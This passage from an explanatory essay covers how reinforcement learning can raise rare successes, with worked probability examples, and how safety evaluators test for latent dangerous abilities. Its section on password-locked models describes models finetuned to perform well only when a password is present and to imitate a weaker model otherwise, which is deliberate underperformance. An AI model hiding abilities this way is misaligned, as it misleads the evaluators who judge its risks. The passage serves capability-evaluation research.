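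The derivation by Karan and colleagues gives a rough measure of what is missing. Let $Z$ be the probability that the base model writes a right solution. The smallest change to its distribution that makes every solution right has a size of

$$-\log_2 Z \text{ bits},$$

where size means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For $Z = 1/1000$ this is about 10 bits, and for one in a million it is about 20. Much depends on whether those bits are the same for every problem. If they tell the model to work backwards, then learning them on a few problems will help with many others. If they are a different piece of luck each time, training on one problem won't help with the next.

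Li and Liu separate rare successes that ordinary sampling can reach from those behind a barrier, which the model could reach only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Making the first kind more common is elicitation, and their formula shows how sharply scores can rise as a result. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the best possible result of training is

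$$\frac{q_{\text{right}}}{q_{\text{wrong}}} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}\, e^{1/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the probability before training and $q$ the probability after it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000. A success rate of one in a thousand would rise to about 96%, but one in a million would rise only to about 2%.

Crossing a barrier requires more, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or information from outside the model. Li and Liu classify such crossings as creation, but they ran no experiments to test their classification.

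Elicitation is especially hard to distinguish from creation when solutions are long. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,024 tries. With twenty steps, it will succeed about once in a million tries, although its skill at each step is the same. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the ten-step problem on about 60% of tries. A large gain, even on problems that seemed impossible, can therefore come from doing familiar steps more reliably.

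Some rare successes are only guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems they checked and, leaving out one unclear case, for 5 of 6 AIME problems. Guessing doesn't explain most of those successes, and it is very unlikely to explain the programming results, because each program had to pass a series of tests.

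### Models that hide an ability

In most of these studies, nobody knows for certain what the base model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by finetuning models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, such a model does badly on a test, but its developers know it has the ability.

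Finetuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Finetuning on one hidden ability could also bring out others. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could only score answers and had no demonstrations, but it was less reliable. As usual with reinforcement learning, a locked model must give some good answers before training can reward them.

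In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) hid abilities more thoroughly and compared several ways of recovering them. Careful prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only finetuning recovered the ability in the models where it was best hidden.

In these experiments, the models were known to have the ability already, and elicitation recovered it quickly from very little data. As with "retention", though, a fast improvement can also come from learning something new. An ability that developers have hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one that a model has never used properly, because the lock may be a thin layer on top of the intact ability, like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small networks.

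### Testing for dangerous abilities

Safety evaluators want to know what a model could do for someone who intends harm, including after that person has finetuned it. Bringing out a latent ability usually takes much less effort than teaching a new one, so two models that score equally poorly on a first try can carry very different risks.

The password experiments suggest that evaluators should finetune a model on good demonstrations before they conclude that it lacks an ability. They should also sample many answers, because if a model succeeds at a task only once in a thousand attempts, someone who can check the results automatically can still get a success by trying a few thousand times, without any training.

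Finding no successes is only limited evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. If 1,000 independent tries at a problem all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In Qu's experiment, the Gemma model that had learned F and G separately failed on all 9,600 tries at the test problems, as did the two Qwen models, so nobody could have predicted from these scores that only Gemma would improve.

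Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately can identify a model that needs only a little help to combine them. Qwen3 knew both operations but couldn't use them together, and finetuning on 300 mixed problems followed by reinforcement learning raised its score from 0% to 98.8%. But these tests can miss abilities. The models that had learned G only inside mixed problems scored 1% or less when Qu asked them to perform G alone, although they used it correctly in some full solutions.
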